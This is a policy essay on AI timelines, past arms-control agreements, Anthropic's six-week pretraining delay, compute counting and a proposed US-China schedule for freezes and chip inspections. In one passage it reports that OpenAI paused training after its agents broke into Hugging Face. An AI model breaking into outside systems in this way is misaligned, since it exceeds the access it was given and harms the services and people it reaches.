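The November forecasts rely heavily on METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of a speed-up this large at under 4 per cent, even in their most aggressive forecast. Depending on the method, they now forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive between February 2027 and mid-2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. Mowshowitz acknowledges that many people remain sceptical, and they can point to tests in which AI still struggles to come up with new research ideas.

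Recent experience is still a reason to take the early dates seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Most forecasters had expected too little progress, and superforecasters did worst. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as the progress they expected in six months took between six and eighteen.

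A government needs a plan that works if AI takes over most AI research during 2027 or 2028, and that doesn't waste the extra time if this takes decades. It does not need to choose one of these dates.

### How long agreements and armies take

Past arms agreements took anything from months to decades:

| Agreement | First round of talks | In operation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea | October 1971 | May 1972, without inspections | 7 months |
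| New START | May 2009 | Inspections from April 2011 | About 2 years |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | November 1981 | Inspections from July 1988 | 6 years 7 months |
| START I | June 1982 | Inspections from March 1995 | 12 years 8 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | Inspections from June 1997 | About 17 years |

If leaders might believe by the end of 2027 that a lead is about to become decisive, talks as quick as New START's should have begun by the end of 2025. New START was quick partly because American and Russian inspectors had been visiting each other's bases for years, but there have been no such visits to AI data centres. Even the long forecasts leave little spare time. If talks began now and took as long as START I, inspectors would arrive in the summer of 2039, about a year before the earliest date Kreps gives for AGI.

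An interim deal can be much faster. In November 2013, Iran and six powers agreed to freeze parts of Iran's nuclear programme for six months. The freeze began eight weeks later, while the full agreement took until July 2015. Inspectors were already working in Iran, so they could start daily visits to its enrichment plants at once. The equivalent for AI would be to get inspectors into data centres for a modest task, such as counting chips, before anyone needs them to enforce a freeze.

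Armed forces can change some things overnight. After the Patriot shootdowns in 2003, the Air Force needed only an order to stop crews from firing without its permission. Training people to work differently takes months or years, and changing equipment can take far longer. Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962, but American missile submarines had no such locks until the 1990s. Large weapons programmes commonly take about a decade to deliver anything, though armies replace cheap drones much sooner.

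Arden could therefore order its coastal batteries this month to wait for an officer before firing. A rule requiring a separate firing unit inside every weapon might not cover Arden's larger ships until the late 2030s, so Arden should not delay the order until the equipment is installed.

### What one company's pause achieves

If treaties are slow, developers might gain time by pausing on their own. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, announced on 30 November that the company had itself slowed down somewhat (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

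Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the announcement, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the main reasons were to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its makers intend.

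The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or roughly one day for every 17 days of delay, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The delay gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues and its competitors keep working. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even if Anthropic stopped completely, another developer would soon reach the same point.

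A company can gain more time by waiting before it uses each new model to do AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the 60- to 90-day wait Amodei proposes for the industry would delay it by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. This result and Lifland's estimates both rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent. Even four months is less time than it took to negotiate the Incidents at Sea Agreement, even though that agreement needed no inspectors.

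The companies' staff seem to understand the problem. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They described intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. Fudan University, in Shanghai, describes a similar proposal for leading laboratories in several countries to stop at the same time under effective verification.

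The length of Anthropic's delay slightly understates its value, because better security makes the model harder for a rival to steal. The delay also gives a frontier company some practice at stopping. OpenAI got similar practice when, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), it paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But neither pause gives Beijing much reason to feel safer. Chinese officials cannot check what Anthropic is doing, and a six-week delay would end before they could agree on what to offer in return.

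### Whether speed is the danger

In a collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps doubts that slowing down would make war less likely and supports a faster race. She cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's abilities and limits and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also expects AGI itself to help, for example by showing leaders how a rival might react to a blockade before they try one.

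Miles Brundage draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. It became fairly stable only after both sides had spent years developing ideas such as mutually assured destruction and getting used to talking to each other, whereas AI could change the situation within weeks or months. As evidence that developers are already cutting corners, Brundage notes that companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do.

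Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about when AGI will arrive. If AGI is 30 years away, reaching it in 15 might well avoid one or two crises. If it is one or two years away, there is no long transition to shorten, and going faster only leaves negotiators less time. The evidence from 2026 favours Brundage's assumption, though it is far from conclusive.

Kreps also assumes that governments can see roughly how far their rivals have progressed. In a fast, secret race, leaders would have to guess, and they would have less time to correct a mistake. The early Cold War was dangerous, but it lasted long enough for people to learn from it. Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline ten months after the Cuban crisis. If the 17 years of the early Cold War had passed in 17 months, the two governments might have faced the next crisis without a hotline.

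Despite their disagreements, Kreps and Brundage both want governments to track compute. Kreps sees it as a way for states to show restraint without intrusive inspections, and Brundage sees it as a basis for verifying safety standards. A government can therefore start counting chips without deciding which of them is right about speed.

### Whether pledges lead to caps

Promises about military use are easier to make than compute limits, so they tend to come first. They might build the trust needed for a compute limit, but they might also replace one by letting leaders claim they have dealt with AI.

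Fujimoto and Benz support starting small. Countries are still working out what they want from military AI, so it may be too early for arms control, but confidence-building measures could prepare for it. Brundage suggests some that would bring the two sides' laboratories into contact, such as visits to each other's research sites, joint safety work and advance notice of major new models. In an encouraging precedent from May 1972, the Americans and Soviets signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement the day before they signed their first limits on nuclear missiles, so the easier agreement did not replace the harder one.

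The week of the Shenzhen understanding was less encouraging. On Monday 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, Washington announced that companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences to import advanced American chips, because the chips might end up in China, as Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes. Data centres anywhere in the world would also need a licence to sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Beijing condemned the rule the next day and promised any necessary countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

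By Friday, Scott Bessent was calling the pledge on military AI one of the trip's major achievements. In the Reuters story on AsiaOne, he also said American laboratories had to keep their lead and that the pledge had "nothing to do with competition".

The pledge survived the chip rule, so use restrictions need not wait for a settlement on compute. But the pledge did not soften the rule or lead to talks on limiting both countries' compute. One week is little evidence, and a government that treats use and compute as separate subjects may make no progress on compute.

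The chip rule is a kind of one-sided compute limit. It may keep some chips from going where nobody can count them. But it also gives China more reason to fear falling behind and to make its own chips, which Bessent said China was already trying to do. Brundage warns that a second supply chain would make the world's chips harder to track.

Whether a pledge builds trust probably depends on whether each side can see the other keeping it. Beijing cannot tell whether an American officer reviewed a target, so years of compliance with the Shenzhen understanding would prove very little. It can, however, see on radar whether American drone boats keep their distance. Officials who want use restrictions to lead to something more should start with rules that the other side can check.

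### What to do first

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, which makes January 2027 a realistic date for the first steps. The table gives two schedules, one for a world where AI may take over AI research in 2027 or 2028 and one for a world where AGI is at least a decade away.

| By | Short timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Orders to wait for an officer before firing on crewed craft; duty officers who answer the telephone; an exchange of lists of the largest data centres | The same |
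| Mid-2027 | Inspectors count the chips at those sites; leading developers in both countries wait at least 90 days before using a new model for AI research | An incidents agreement for uncrewed craft; location reporting on new chips |
| End of 2027 | A freeze on larger training runs, renewable every six months | Talks on a full register of chips |
| 2030 | A treaty that replaces the freeze, with a low cap that falls every year | Inspections of the register; secure monitoring hardware in new chips; simple firing units in new drones |
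| 2035 | Regular reviews of whether hidden sites have become dangerous | A treaty on training caps, ready to take effect if a decisive lead looks likely |

Governments can begin some of this at home. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, suggests that domestic regulation might sensibly come before an international agreement. The United States could impose the 90-day wait on American companies first, invite Chinese observers to check compliance, and set an end date in case China does not follow. The wait would reassure people in Washington only if China did the same.

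The short schedule is very ambitious, and the freeze at the end of 2027 is the step most likely to fail. If the freeze fails, the firing orders will still be in force, and each government will at least know roughly how many chips the other has.

A government that is unsure which schedule to follow should follow the short one through the chip count. Counting early would do little harm if AGI turns out to be decades away, but a count that starts in 2029 may come too late if AGI arrives sooner. If AI systems then begin to match human research methods they have never seen, the government should move straight to the freeze.
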